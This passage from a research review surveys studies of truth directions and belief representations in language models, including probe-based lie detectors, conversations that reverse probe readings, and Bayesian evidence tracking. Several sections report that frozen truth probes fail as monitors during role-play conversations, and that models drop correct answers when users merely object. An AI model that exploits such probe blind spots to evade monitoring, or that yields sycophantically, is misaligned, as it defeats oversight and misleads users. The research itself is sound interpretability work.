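### Random and consistent falsehoods

False attributes in the artificial language are random, but people often repeat the same falsehoods. Suppose instead that every false text gives the same wrong attribute for a given subject, so that false texts always pair France with Rome. A model given T can then predict both true and false texts perfectly. Without T, its loss is H₂(ρ), so T still reduces the loss by H₂(ρ).

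The model would therefore still benefit from tracking which kind of text it is reading, but it could distinguish truth from falsehood only by how often each appeared. At ρ = 0.5, the two kinds would be interchangeable. If most texts repeated a misconception, the model would memorise it and treat the truth as the mismatch.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small transformers on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. Krestnikov then compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of all the errors the data generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution 50% of the combined probability.

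When the errors were random, the correct solution's share was 59.0% in a model with 86 million parameters, though smaller models did not favor the correct solution. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the share was 48.8%, and differences in length between the solutions explained most of the small shortfall from 50%. Another false rule gave a correct share of 55.6%, so consistency is not the whole explanation. The experiment measured outputs rather than truth directions, but it supports the idea that training on prediction alone does little to favor the truth over an equally common and consistent falsehood.

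The artificial language has no negation either. Models trained on it learn whether an attribute belongs to a subject, which is closer to Bürger and colleagues' polarity-sensitive direction than to their general truth direction. This leaves unexplained how models combine the match between subject and attribute with "not".

### False context in Llama-3-8B

If the hypothesis is right, a language model should rely less on facts it learned in training when the preceding text contains false statements. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B with 128 sets of CounterFact sentences about which languages people speak. The correct answer was about 4.55 times as probable after two true sentences as after two false ones (a difference of 1.52 in negative log-probability).

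They then steered the model at layer 11 by adding three times the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements. This tended to make the correct answer more probable, even after false sentences. So the direction affects the model's predictions in the situation the theory describes. But it might do so by making correct answers more likely in general, without changing how the model assesses the earlier sentences.

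False context can also make a model less accurate through mechanisms that don't require it to infer whether the text is truthful, such as copying. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models worked examples with correct or incorrect answers and decoded predictions from each layer. The two kinds of example had similar effects in early layers, but after a "critical layer", accuracy with the incorrect examples fell steadily. Removing a set of late attention heads that copied wrong answers from the examples reduced this effect, so these heads were part of the cause.

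The comparison also lacks a baseline with no preceding sentences, so we can't tell how much of the 4.55-fold difference comes from false sentences doing harm and how much from true ones helping. Both effects are possible. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, measured how different sentences change the logit of "Berlin" after "The capital of Germany is":

| Preceding sentence | Change in logit |
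|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

A true sentence about another country raised the probability of the correct language, while a true remark about computers lowered it. A better test of the hypothesis would put true or false sentences about an unrelated subject, such as arithmetic, before the question about languages. If false arithmetic lowered the probability of the correct language more than true arithmetic did, neither copying nor practice with similar questions could easily explain the difference.

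### What happens in full-sized models

Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as one way a truth direction can arise, and probably not the only one. They also looked for the two phases in saved versions of Pythia-6.9B, a model trained on ordinary web text. Each input was a series of four CounterFact statements, of which the first three were either all true or all false. They used a probe to predict which.

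| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC | Extra entropy after false context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.467 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.587 | 0.219 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.754 | 0.355 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.799 | 0.419 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.831 | 0.518 |

Entropy here measures how uncertain the model is about the last word. All three measures rose together for most of training, unlike in the small models. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the phases overlap because a real model keeps encountering new facts. The best sign of a separate second phase is that the extra entropy grew by about a quarter after step 80,000, when the model had already learned most of the facts. The probe improved gradually, whereas Wen and colleagues found that models' answers swung abruptly between truth and plausibility.

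The proposed mechanism did not appear in Pythia, where the separation between true and false contexts developed gradually over many layers instead of arising from normalisation. The experiments therefore support the claim that next-token prediction can produce a truth direction, but they do not show how large models compute one.

They also don't explain why one direction would work for different subjects, as it did when Marks and Tegmark's probes transferred from number comparisons to Spanish vocabulary. The artificial language contains only one kind of fact, and each CounterFact model learned only one kind. In the simplest model, the probe reads a coordinate that is the same for every fact, so a shared direction would be expected. Training a small model on several kinds of fact, then testing the probe on a kind left out of the probe's own training data, would show whether this happens.

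## Does the truth direction survive a long context or conversation?

Researchers usually fit truth probes on short statements with no text before them, but models mostly work with long prompts and conversations. Earlier text can affect their answers. Ravfogel and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B was less likely to complete a fact correctly after two false sentences than after two true ones. If a probe's scores change late in a conversation, the activations for the statements may have moved along the truth direction, or the direction itself may have changed.

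### Moving statements and turning directions

Suppose that, with no preceding text, true answers have the activation (2, 0) and false ones (−2, 0). The truth direction is then (1, 0), and a frozen probe along it gives scores of 2 and −2.

A conversation might move the true answer to a question on its topic to (−1, 0) and the false answer to (1, 0), while unrelated facts stay where they were. The direction (1, 0) still separates true from false for most questions, but these two answers have swapped sides. The frozen probe detects the swap because it now scores the false answer higher.

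The conversation might instead move all true answers to (0, 2) and all false ones to (0, −2). The frozen probe would then give every answer a score of 0, as if the model no longer distinguished true from false. A probe refitted on activations from the conversation would still separate the answers perfectly, along (0, 1). Researchers measure this kind of change by computing the vector from false to true answers in each condition and finding the angle between the two vectors. Here the vectors are (4, 0) and (0, 4), so the direction has turned by 90 degrees.

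The two measurements are related. Let u be the frozen probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and let v be the vector from the false answer to the true one in the new context. The gap between the two answers' scores is

u · v = |v| cos θ,

where θ is the angle between u and v. A turn of 60 degrees halves the gap unless v also becomes longer, and a turn of more than 90 degrees reverses the ranking. A smaller gap on its own therefore doesn't reveal what changed.

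If every answer in a conversation switched sides along the truth direction, the direction itself could equally well be described as having reversed. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need some facts that the conversation shouldn't affect. It also helps to report results from frozen and refitted probes together, as Jayabahu recommends.

### How far context turns the vector

In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma directly measured how far context turns the truth direction. They wrote four prompts for each statement, telling the model to support it or refute it, with and without a passage of context such as a fact-checker's evidence or a film synopsis. Supporting a true statement or refuting a false one counted as a true response. They recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model responded, and kept only statements for which the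 model followed all four instructions.

The truth vector for a statement is the activation for the true response minus the activation for the false one. With v_c for the vector with context and v_nc for the vector without it, the two measures are

θ = arccos[ (v_c · v_nc) / (|v_c| |v_nc|) ]

relative magnitude = |v_c|² / |v_nc|².

Both are averages over statements, computed separately at each layer. If v_nc is (2, 0) and v_c is (2, 2), the angle is 45 degrees and the relative magnitude is 8/4 = 2. The formula squares the lengths, so a relative magnitude of 2 means the two activations are 1.41 times as far apart. A frozen probe along (1, 0) would not detect either change, because the gap in its scores is 2 in each case.

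The experiments covered four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, and the angle followed a similar pattern in all of them:

- In the early layers, it was close to 90 degrees.
- In the middle layers, it fell sharply. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B reached their minimum near layer 15, and Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B between layers 20 and 25.
- In the late layers, it levelled off or rose again, depending on the dataset. It never reached zero.

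The right angles in the early layers probably mean very little. Probes were usually inaccurate there, and unrelated vectors with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. The middle layers are more informative, because the vectors with and without context became most alike at depths where probes often worked best.

Context that contradicted the model's stored knowledge turned the vector further than context that agreed with it. Adding any text turns the vector somewhat, so Adarsh and colleagues also tried five kinds of irrelevant context, ranging from random characters to passages about other statements. In the last layer of the Llama model, contradictory passages turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees more than irrelevant text did. Passages that agreed with stored knowledge turned it between 10 degrees less and 2 degrees more than irrelevant text did. In the two smaller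 models, relevant context mainly lengthened the vector. The changes in length were modest. The largest relative magnitude in the last layer of any model was 1.34, which corresponds to an increase in distance of at most about 16%.

A problem with these measures is that they don't depend on which statements are true. For a single statement, the truth vector is the difference between the "support" and "refute" activations, and the truth label only determines which is subtracted from the other. Changing the label reverses both v_c and v_nc, so the angle between them and their relative magnitude stay the same. The results therefore show that context changes how a model represents the difference between supporting and refuting a claim. To find out whether a shared truth direction also turns, one would have to average the vectors over many statements before comparing them.

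The angle by which the truth direction turned was also a poor guide to whether the context had changed a model's answer. Adarsh and colleagues compared the angle with the change in the probability of "True" minus the probability of "False", and found only weak correlations in all four models. For relative magnitude, the correlation reached 0.6 to 0.8 in the middle layers on some datasets but was inconsistent across others.

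*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports a clearer case of a turning direction, though the direction represents whether a request leaves out information the model needs to answer it, rather than truth. In three of four models, probes fitted on single questions had AUROCs of only 0.20 to 0.55 on conversations. Refitted probes reached 0.925 to 0.935, and the new direction lay 57 to 81 degrees from the subspace spanned by the single-question directions. In one model, removing the model's own replies from the context raised the single-question probe's AUROC from 0.789 to 0.829, so those replies caused some of the probe's errors. However, the refitted probes may not have detected missing information, because the labels were also largely predictable from features of the conversation's design, such as turn number and text length.

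### The margin score and the opposite-day control

Lampinen and colleagues kept the direction fixed and followed individual answers through a conversation. They worked mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B. At each point in a conversation, they used a logistic regression probe to score a filled-in "Yes" and a filled-in "No" for each question, and computed a *margin*:

margin = score of the factual answer − score of the non-factual answer.

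If the factual answer scores 2 and the non-factual one −2, the margin is 4. If the scores later change to −1 and 1, the margin is −2, which means the probe now scores the non-factual answer higher.

The subtraction removes any shift that affects both answers equally. If both original scores fell by 3, to −1 and −5, the margin would still be 4. This happened to some extent in one experiment, where a conversation lowered the scores of all answers.

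The first probe, fitted only on questions with no preceding text, reversed on "opposite day", when Gemma was instructed to give opposite answers. The probe was probably tracking the expected reply rather than the truth. Gemma was following the instruction, as its accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. A probe for ethical answers reversed in the same way.

Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day versions of the general questions to the training data and labelled the answers by whether they were actually true. Like the rival rounds in Jayabahu's game, these examples separate the truth from the expected reply. Without them, a reversed margin later in a conversation might only mean that the model expected to give a different reply. Lampinen and colleagues used the probe trained on this data for their main experiments.

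### What changed and what stayed the same

The first of these experiments used two scripted conversations. One was part of a published discussion with another model about whether that model was conscious. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Lampinen and colleagues included the second because its questions have less disputable answers than questions such as "Do you experience qualia?"

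The margins for general facts stayed roughly the same in both conversations, while those for questions about the conversation's own topic became negative. Gemma's answers changed in a similar way, as its accuracy on each set of questions shows:

| Questions | No preceding text | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
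| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

The probe still separated true from false answers on general facts, so the conversation had moved the answers on its topic along the direction rather than reversing the direction itself. The probe also gave no sign that the model knew the right answers while giving wrong ones. After the chakra conversation, the model answered every question about chakras wrongly, and the probe also ranked the wrong answers higher.

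The reversal appeared in every layer where the probe worked reliably, from about layer 24 onwards. It appeared with or without the opposite-day control, which made the probe robust to explicit instructions to lie but not to these conversations. Directions found with CCS, which uses no truth labels, did even worse, and after a long conversation they often misclassified general facts as well.

Several variations help to narrow down the cause:

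- **The model's own replies.** Lampinen and colleagues repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies. The margins reversed much as they had with the script.
- **An argument.** In a script where two copies of a model debate whether they are conscious, the margins swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking.
- **A correction.** At the end of the chakra conversation, the researchers added an exchange in which the user asks for a review and the model criticises its earlier replies. This moved the margins much of the way back, though they stayed negative.
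- **Fiction.** After the model had written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margins barely changed. A story about a conscious language model with the same name as the tested model had a somewhat larger effect, but still much less than the conversations.
- **Model size.** The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed a similar but weaker reversal, and the 4-billion version barely changed. The smallest model may simply be worse at using a long context.

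A conversation can also reverse the effect of steering. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a new direction at the token just before the answer, where it predicted whether the correct answer was "Yes". With no preceding text, adding this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes" to questions about chakras. After the chakra conversation, adding it made Gemma more likely to answer "No". The effect did not reverse in the consciousness conversation. These experiments used a different direction at a different token, so they don't show whether the model uses the direction used to compute the margins.

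### Role-play or changed belief?

Lampinen and colleagues interpret the reversals as role-play. In their view, the model represents as factual whatever fits the character it is playing, and its underlying knowledge stays the same. The alternative is that the conversation changes what the model believes, in the sense that it would now defend and reason from the new claims.

The argument between two copies is the best evidence for role-play. Someone being persuaded probably wouldn't change sides at every turn, but an actor reading both parts would. The weak effect of stories also suggests role-play, since a story can contain the same kind of claims without giving the model a part. The quick recovery after the correction is consistent with role-play too, although a person who had been misled might recover just as quickly after hearing a good objection.

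Scripted conversations work as well as the model's own, but this is less informative because a transformer's activations depend only on its weights and the text so far, not on who wrote it. The experiment mainly shows that the reversal does not require a script in another model's style.

The opposite-day control does not distinguish between the two explanations either. A character who gives opposite answers as a game still knows the right ones, so the character's beliefs match the truth in both halves of the training data. A probe trained on this data could therefore track what the current character believes. Such a probe would pass the opposite-day test, but its output would reverse in the chakra conversation, where the character sincerely holds false beliefs.

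*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* suggests that a probe can do better than this. Von Klinski and colleagues gave models a one-line role, such as a staunch flat-earther, then presented true and false answers to questions the character would get wrong. They had trained their probe on simple facts, negated facts and questions where the prompt demanded the wrong answer, much like opposite day. The probe scored true answers above false ones with an AUROC of 0.976 in Llama-3.3-70B and at least 0.900 in two Gemma models, including the Gemma 3 27B that Lampinen and colleagues used.

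The disagreement could come from differences in the probes or in the prompts. Von Klinski and colleagues trained their probe on more varied data and read it at the end of the reply instead of at "Yes" or "No". They also tested single questions, with no earlier replies in character. Running their probe on the chakra conversation would show which difference matters. If it still ranked the true answers higher, the model would have kept a representation of the truth that Lampinen and colleagues' probe did not detect.

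Evidence also suggests that playing a role usually leaves a model's assessment of other people's claims intact. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black had Llama-3.3-70B play historical figures such as Darwin, using either a prompt or a series of biographical questions and answers. They scored false claims that people of the period believed, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. The model reliably took on the prompted characters, but these claims scored only slightly higher than other falsehoods on the same topics. Sturgeon and colleagues presented the claims as the user's words, whereas Lampinen and colleagues presented answers as the model's. A character's views may affect readings of the model's own answers much more.

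Sturgeon and colleagues compared these characters with a case of *emergent misalignment*, in which training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave much more widely. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, this training raised the scores of claims that denied or endorsed historical atrocities by 0.28. Training on examples of a historical character raised the scores of that character's false beliefs by only 0.05. When a user challenged their false claims, the misaligned model defended them in 56% of cases and the trained characters in 14%. The truth direction itself also turned by about 55 degrees, so both kinds of change occurred together. Nobody has shown a comparable commitment to false claims after the conversations that Lampinen and colleagues studied, and the same challenge test would be a good way to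 look for it.

#### Probes that follow the model's answer

A frozen probe may also give higher scores to answers that a model sticks to, even wrong ones. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, fitted a probe to predict whether Qwen2.5-7B's first answer to a trivia question was correct, then applied it after the user had replied. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.65 when the user argued for a wrong answer. When the user only asked the model to answer again, 81 wrong answers stayed wrong, yet their scores rose by 0.32 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores also rose when the model switched to the correct answer, so the probe seemed to track persistence or commitment more than truth.

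This result held in Llama-3-8B but failed in four other models when Tran tested the probes on new questions. On the training questions, the scores of persistent errors rose in every model, but this was almost guaranteed. Training had made the probe score those particular activations very low, so nearly any change would raise their scores. The result doesn't directly explain the reversals in Gemma, because Lampinen and colleagues asked new questions and supplied both answers themselves. It does show that repetition alone can raise a frozen probe's score, with no new information about the facts.

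#### What the conversations leave open

Lampinen and colleagues list several limits of their study. They studied only a few conversations, because each needs its own set of questions. They took their readings after the answer, so they could not check whether the representations cause the model's answers. Asking the question might itself change the role the model is playing. They did not identify the mechanism behind the reversals.

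For monitoring, the probe's failure may matter more than whether the model is role-playing or believes the false claims about chakras. In either case, a frozen probe like theirs would classify those claims as factual just when a user most needs a warning.

### How much do models' stated views change?

The reversals come from a few scripts, but many models' answers change as text accumulates. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), Geng, Chen and colleagues recorded models' positions before and after four activities. In the first, two models debated opposite sides. In the second, one model tried to persuade another over ten rounds. Both activities used safety questions and moral dilemmas. In the other two, models read long political texts or researched political topics on the web, then answered survey questions on issues such as gun control.

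The researchers measured the position a model stated and the position implied by an action, such as which tool it chose for a task. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each changed, with the stated position first.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
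| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |

After reading, the models' stated positions tended to move towards the politics of the text. Asking the question twice might change some answers, but that would not explain why they moved in this direction. For conservative texts, the effect generally grew as the models read more, from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens. Geng and colleagues suggest that the models had more room to move in a conservative direction because most of their initial answers were progressive.

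During persuasion, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 changed their stated positions mostly in the early rounds, while their actions kept changing as the conversation went on. This is some evidence against a single belief that guides both and changes once. But actions also depend on other things, such as the details of the task and the model's safety training.

Geng and colleagues use "belief" only for these outward measures and did not examine activations. Most of their questions concern values, so there is no agreed true answer to test a truth probe against. The results show that context can change a model's positions on a large scale, but either role-play or persuasion could explain the changes. Role-play is especially plausible in the debates, which begin by assigning each model a side.

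To see what in the texts caused the change, Geng and colleagues removed the sentences closest in meaning to each survey topic. Grok 4 changed its position in 90% of cases after reading the full conservative texts, and in 83% to 90% of cases after reading them with up to 200 of those sentences removed. The researchers conclude that a text's overall framing matters more than specific information about the topic. However, the 50 most relevant sentences alone also changed its position in 90% of cases. Either part of the text was apparently enough, so it is hard to say that one mattered more.

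For short factual questions, Tran could separate the influences more cleanly by changing a single message from the user. Qwen2.5-7B had answered 119 of 200 trivia questions correctly and 81 incorrectly:

| User's message | Wrong answers that became correct | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the model to answer again | 0 | 5 |
| Says the answer seems wrong | 12 | 71 |
| States the correct answer | 57 | 10 |
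| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |

None of these messages gave a reason or cited a source. Naming an answer was enough to move the model towards it, and a vague objection mostly turned correct answers into wrong ones. So when a model changes its answer in a conversation, that is weak evidence that it has evaluated anything it was told.

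## How do activations move as evidence comes in?

The conversations that reversed Lampinen and colleagues' truth scores contained little that a careful reader would count as evidence. To judge whether a model responds properly to evidence, researchers need to know how far its belief should move. They can calculate this with Bayes' rule when they know the relevant probabilities, so most experiments use artificial tasks in which those probabilities can be worked out. But the models in these tasks track hidden quantities, such as the average of a list of numbers, rather than the truth of statements.

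### Adding up evidence

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each new piece of evidence has a *likelihood ratio*: how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how probable it would be if the claim were false. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this ratio. With logarithms, the multiplication becomes addition:

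new log-odds = old log-odds + log(likelihood ratio).

Suppose a claim starts with a probability of 0.5, and three independent pieces of evidence each have a likelihood ratio of 3. The odds go from 1 to 3 to 9 to 27, so the probability goes from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.9 to about 0.964. Each piece raises the probability by less than the one before, but it always raises the log-odds by log 3, or about 1.10. The pieces must be independent once we know whether the claim is true, so a news report and a copy of it count as one piece.

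A probe fitted by logistic regression treats its score as log-odds, which the logistic function converts into a probability. A single direction could represent a model's belief about a yes-or-no claim in the same way, with equally strong pieces of evidence each moving the activation the same distance along it. A direction could also track the probability itself. In that case, if the claim started at even odds and each piece of evidence tripled the odds, the third piece would move the activation only about a quarter as far as the first. AUROC can't distinguish the two cases, because they rank claims in the same order.

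### More than two possibilities

With three competing hypotheses, a belief consists of three probabilities that add up to 1. Two of them determine the third, so every possible belief is a point in a triangle, called a *belief simplex*. Each corner represents certainty in one hypothesis, and at the centre all three are equally likely. With four hypotheses the simplex is a tetrahedron, and with k hypotheses it has k − 1 dimensions. A single direction would lose information. For example, a probe for the first hypothesis gives the same score to the beliefs (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5).

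For a continuous quantity, the possible beliefs may form a curve. Consider a model that predicts the next number in a list of whole numbers from 0 to 999. Its prediction consists of 1,000 probabilities, which make up one point in a 999-dimensional simplex. Bell-shaped predictions with the same width and different centres form a curve in this simplex. The curve can't be straight, because the midpoint between a prediction centred on 300 and one centred on 700 has two humps, not a single hump at 500. Researchers call such a curve, or a surface with more dimensions, a *belief manifold*.

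However, whether the line bends depends on the coordinates. In log-probability coordinates, the same bell curves lie on a straight line, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the model's output. A model could use either arrangement or neither, so researchers have to measure the shape.

### Belief states in small transformers

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues looked for a belief simplex in small transformers. They trained them on text from *hidden Markov models*, which move between hidden states and output a token at each step. An observer sees only the tokens and has to infer the state.

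One of their examples outputs a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. If an observer starts reading at an unknown point, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities for what the machine will output next:

| Tokens so far | The fixed 0 | The fixed 1 | The random bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

In general, if η is the current list of probabilities, the belief after token x is

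η′ = ηT(x) / sum of the entries of ηT(x),

where T(x) is a matrix with the probability of outputting x while moving from each state to each other state.

In the last two rows, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the beliefs differ. The token after next is certain to be 0 after "0, 1", but has only a 1/4 chance of being 0 after "1, 0". A model that kept only its next-token probabilities would lose information it needs one step later.

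The main experiment used a machine, Mess3, with three hidden states and three tokens. Each token squeezes the triangle of possible beliefs into a smaller, distorted copy of itself, so after many tokens the ideal observer's beliefs form a fractal. Shai and colleagues recorded the transformer's 64-number activations at the last layer, then fitted the linear map (plus a constant) that best predicted the correct beliefs from them. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal. The map still worked when they fitted it on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the map could not produce the fractal from unrelated activations.

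To test whether the model represents more than its next prediction, Shai and colleagues used another machine, because in Mess3, beliefs that are far apart in the triangle also lead to different next-token probabilities. This machine outputs two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. It has 36 possible belief states, many with identical next-token predictions. Distances between the model's representations matched distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). No single layer contained the full arrangement, so they had to combine activations from all layers to recover it. Researchers usually look for truth with a probe at one layer, which could miss a belief stored across layers.

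The linear maps recover probabilities, not log-odds, so equal pieces of evidence don't change those probabilities by equal amounts. Accurate prediction doesn't require a model to arrange its beliefs linearly, since a hand-built transformer predicts the two-bit machine perfectly without doing so. The linear arrangement that ordinary training produces is therefore an empirical finding.

Shai and colleagues did not test whether the models use these representations to update their beliefs. Their machines also had only three to five states and two or three tokens. For natural language, the simplex would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a model would have to compress it. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) extends the Mess3 experiment to models of many sizes. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) uses text closer to real language.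 Researchers steer a language model along one of eight unrelated directions as it writes the text, then test whether a small transformer trained on that text tracks which direction is active. In all these experiments, the belief is about how the text was generated, not whether its statements are true.

### The sign of the evidence and the amount

In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) studied how a model adds up evidence and whether it uses the result. They trained 45 transformers, each with 4,051 parameters, on text made of groups of three symbols. One symbol, the parent, stands for a hidden cause that is either plus or minus. The other two, the children, each match the parent's value with probability p, which is 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 depending on which of three alphabets the group uses. The symbols appear in random order, so the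 model often reads the children first and has to infer the parent from them.

Each child is one piece of evidence about the parent, with a likelihood ratio of p/(1 − p). If p is 0.9, one plus child gives odds of 9 and a probability of 0.9 that the parent is plus. Two plus children give odds of 81 and a probability of about 0.988. A plus and a minus cancel, and the probability returns to 0.5. For one alphabet in each model, training never included predicting the parent from both children, so the model could answer correctly there only by applying what it had learned from the other two alphabets.

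After the attention step, one direction in the residual stream tracked the sign of the evidence but not its amount. Activations along it took only three values (positive, negative and zero) because attention roughly averages the two symbols. If a plus child contributes 1 and a minus child −1, two plus children average to 1, the same as one plus child. A probe along this direction would therefore give the same score to a belief of 0.9 and a belief of 0.988.

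The model recovers the amount mainly in the final normalisation step, which rescales the vector to a standard size. The vector also has a component that represents which of the three symbols the model has read, the parent or one of the children. The components for the three symbols add up to zero, so the average of any two is minus half of the third, and this part of the vector is much shorter once the model has read two symbols. If it made up nearly the whole vector, rescaling would double everything else, including the evidence, and Bayes' rule requires the log-odds to double when two children agree. On the held-out alphabet, the vector shrank only 67% as much as on the others, and the log-odds fell short of double. Normalisation also made true and false pairs linearly separable in Ravfogel and colleagues' smallest model.

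To test whether the models use this direction, Mohammadpour and Franke moved activations along it after one child. Bayes' rule predicts more than a change in the model's prediction of the parent. If q is the probability that the parent is plus, the other child should be plus with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

When p and q are both 0.9, this gives 0.82. As the researchers varied the strength of the intervention, the two predictions changed together according to this formula, most accurately for p = 0.9. This is stronger evidence that the model uses the direction like a belief than a change in one answer would be, because a direction that only made the "plus parent" symbol more likely would not also adjust the prediction for the other child. However, the experiment involved a hidden cause in an artificial language and a model about a million times smaller than many chatbots.

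### Context and steering in one sum

Full-sized models are too complex for this kind of complete account, but researchers can still test whether different influences add up in log-odds. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked the model whether it would say various statements, after up to 128 earlier exchanges in which it had apparently answered as a particular character would, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. At the same time, they steered it towards or away from that character with a difference-in-means vector.

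They treat the probability of an answer that fits the character as the model's belief that it should act as that character, and they describe it with four fitted numbers, a, b, γ and α:

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α).

Here m is the strength of the steering, N is the number of earlier exchanges, and b is the log-odds when both are zero. Suppose a = 1, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. The two kinds of answer are equally likely when the log-odds are zero. Without steering, this happens when √N = 4, after 16 exchanges. Steering with m = 2 adds 2 to the log-odds, so √N only has to reach 2, which takes 4 exchanges.

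The formula predicted the model's average answers at steering strengths that weren't used to fit it, with a correlation of 0.98. It also predicted how many exchanges the model needed to reach the halfway point (r = 0.97). The second result is more informative, because many S-shaped curves would correlate strongly with data that rise from near 0 to near 1. A general push towards "Yes" can't explain the effect of steering, because the character's answer to half of the questions was "No".

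Bigelow and colleagues interpret the context as evidence and steering as a change in the *prior*, the belief before any evidence. At any one context length, the two are interchangeable because either can produce the same shift in the log-odds. They differ in that the shift from steering stays the same as the context grows. Because of the exponent, later exchanges count for less. In the example, 16 exchanges move the log-odds only four times as far as one does, whereas 16 independent pieces of evidence would move them 16 times as far. This may be reasonable, because each further narcissistic answer from the same person provides less new information.

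The sum describes averages over many prompts better than individual answers, and it fails under strong steering. It held for steering strengths between −3 and 3 for three of the five characters, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. In a few other models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues studied only two-way choices about which character to play, a setting closer to Lampinen and colleagues' role-play explanation than to truth. A comparable experiment on truth would vary the amount of evidence for a factual claim while steering along a truth direction.

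### Curved beliefs about a list of numbers

*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of beliefs about a continuous quantity in an existing language model. The researchers gave Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, or bell curve. The mean μ sets the curve's centre, and the standard deviation σ sets its width. The lists contain no explanation, so the model has to infer μ and σ from the numbers.

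The Llama 3 models have a separate token for every number from 0 to 999, so the next-token probabilities at each comma directly give the model's predicted distribution for the next number. After about 100 numbers, this prediction closely matched the distribution that produced the list. A hundred numbers are too few to show a clear bell shape, so the smoothness of the prediction suggests that the model is biased toward bell curves from the start.

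Sarfati and colleagues then collected activations at the commas for two sets of lists. One set had means from 300 to 700 and a standard deviation of 100, and the other had a mean of 500 and standard deviations from 20 to 200. In a PCA plot, the activations for each set formed a smooth, clearly curved line, and the two lines ran at right angles to each other. Models from the Llama, LFM and OLMo families showed similar structures.

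If the model represented the mean and the standard deviation as independent features, one could predict the activation for any combination by adding the two shifts. This failed for combinations far from the two measured lines. Some failure is to be expected even in a model that works directly with log-probabilities, because the log-probability of a number x under a normal distribution is

xμ/σ² − x²/(2σ²) + a constant.

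The first term depends on μ/σ², so the effect of raising the mean by 100 depends on the width.

### A sudden change in the evidence

Sarfati and colleagues drew 1,000 numbers from a distribution with a mean of 300, then switched without warning to a mean of 700, keeping the standard deviation at 100. The mean of the model's prediction moved quickly to 700, but the prediction also became much wider and took about 300 tokens to return to the correct width. The activations followed a matching path, leaving the region for 300, passing through one that corresponds to high uncertainty, and settling in the region for 700.

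This differs greatly from an ideal observer who assumes that all the numbers come from one unchanging normal distribution. Such an observer gives the old numbers as much weight as the new ones. If n₁ numbers came from before the switch and n₂ from after it, the predicted mean and standard deviation are approximately

mean = (300n₁ + 700n₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

standard deviation = √[100² + 400² × n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)²].

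After 300 new numbers, this observer would predict a mean of about 392 and a standard deviation of about 196, but by then the model had already settled near 700 and 100.

It is reasonable for the model to discard the old numbers quickly. The observer is "ideal" only if the distribution never changes, and someone who considered a switch possible would also discard them quickly. Some evidence suggests that the model learns to expect switches. When a list alternated between the two means every 1,000 numbers, the model's prediction adapted faster after the later switches, and its activations took a more direct path.

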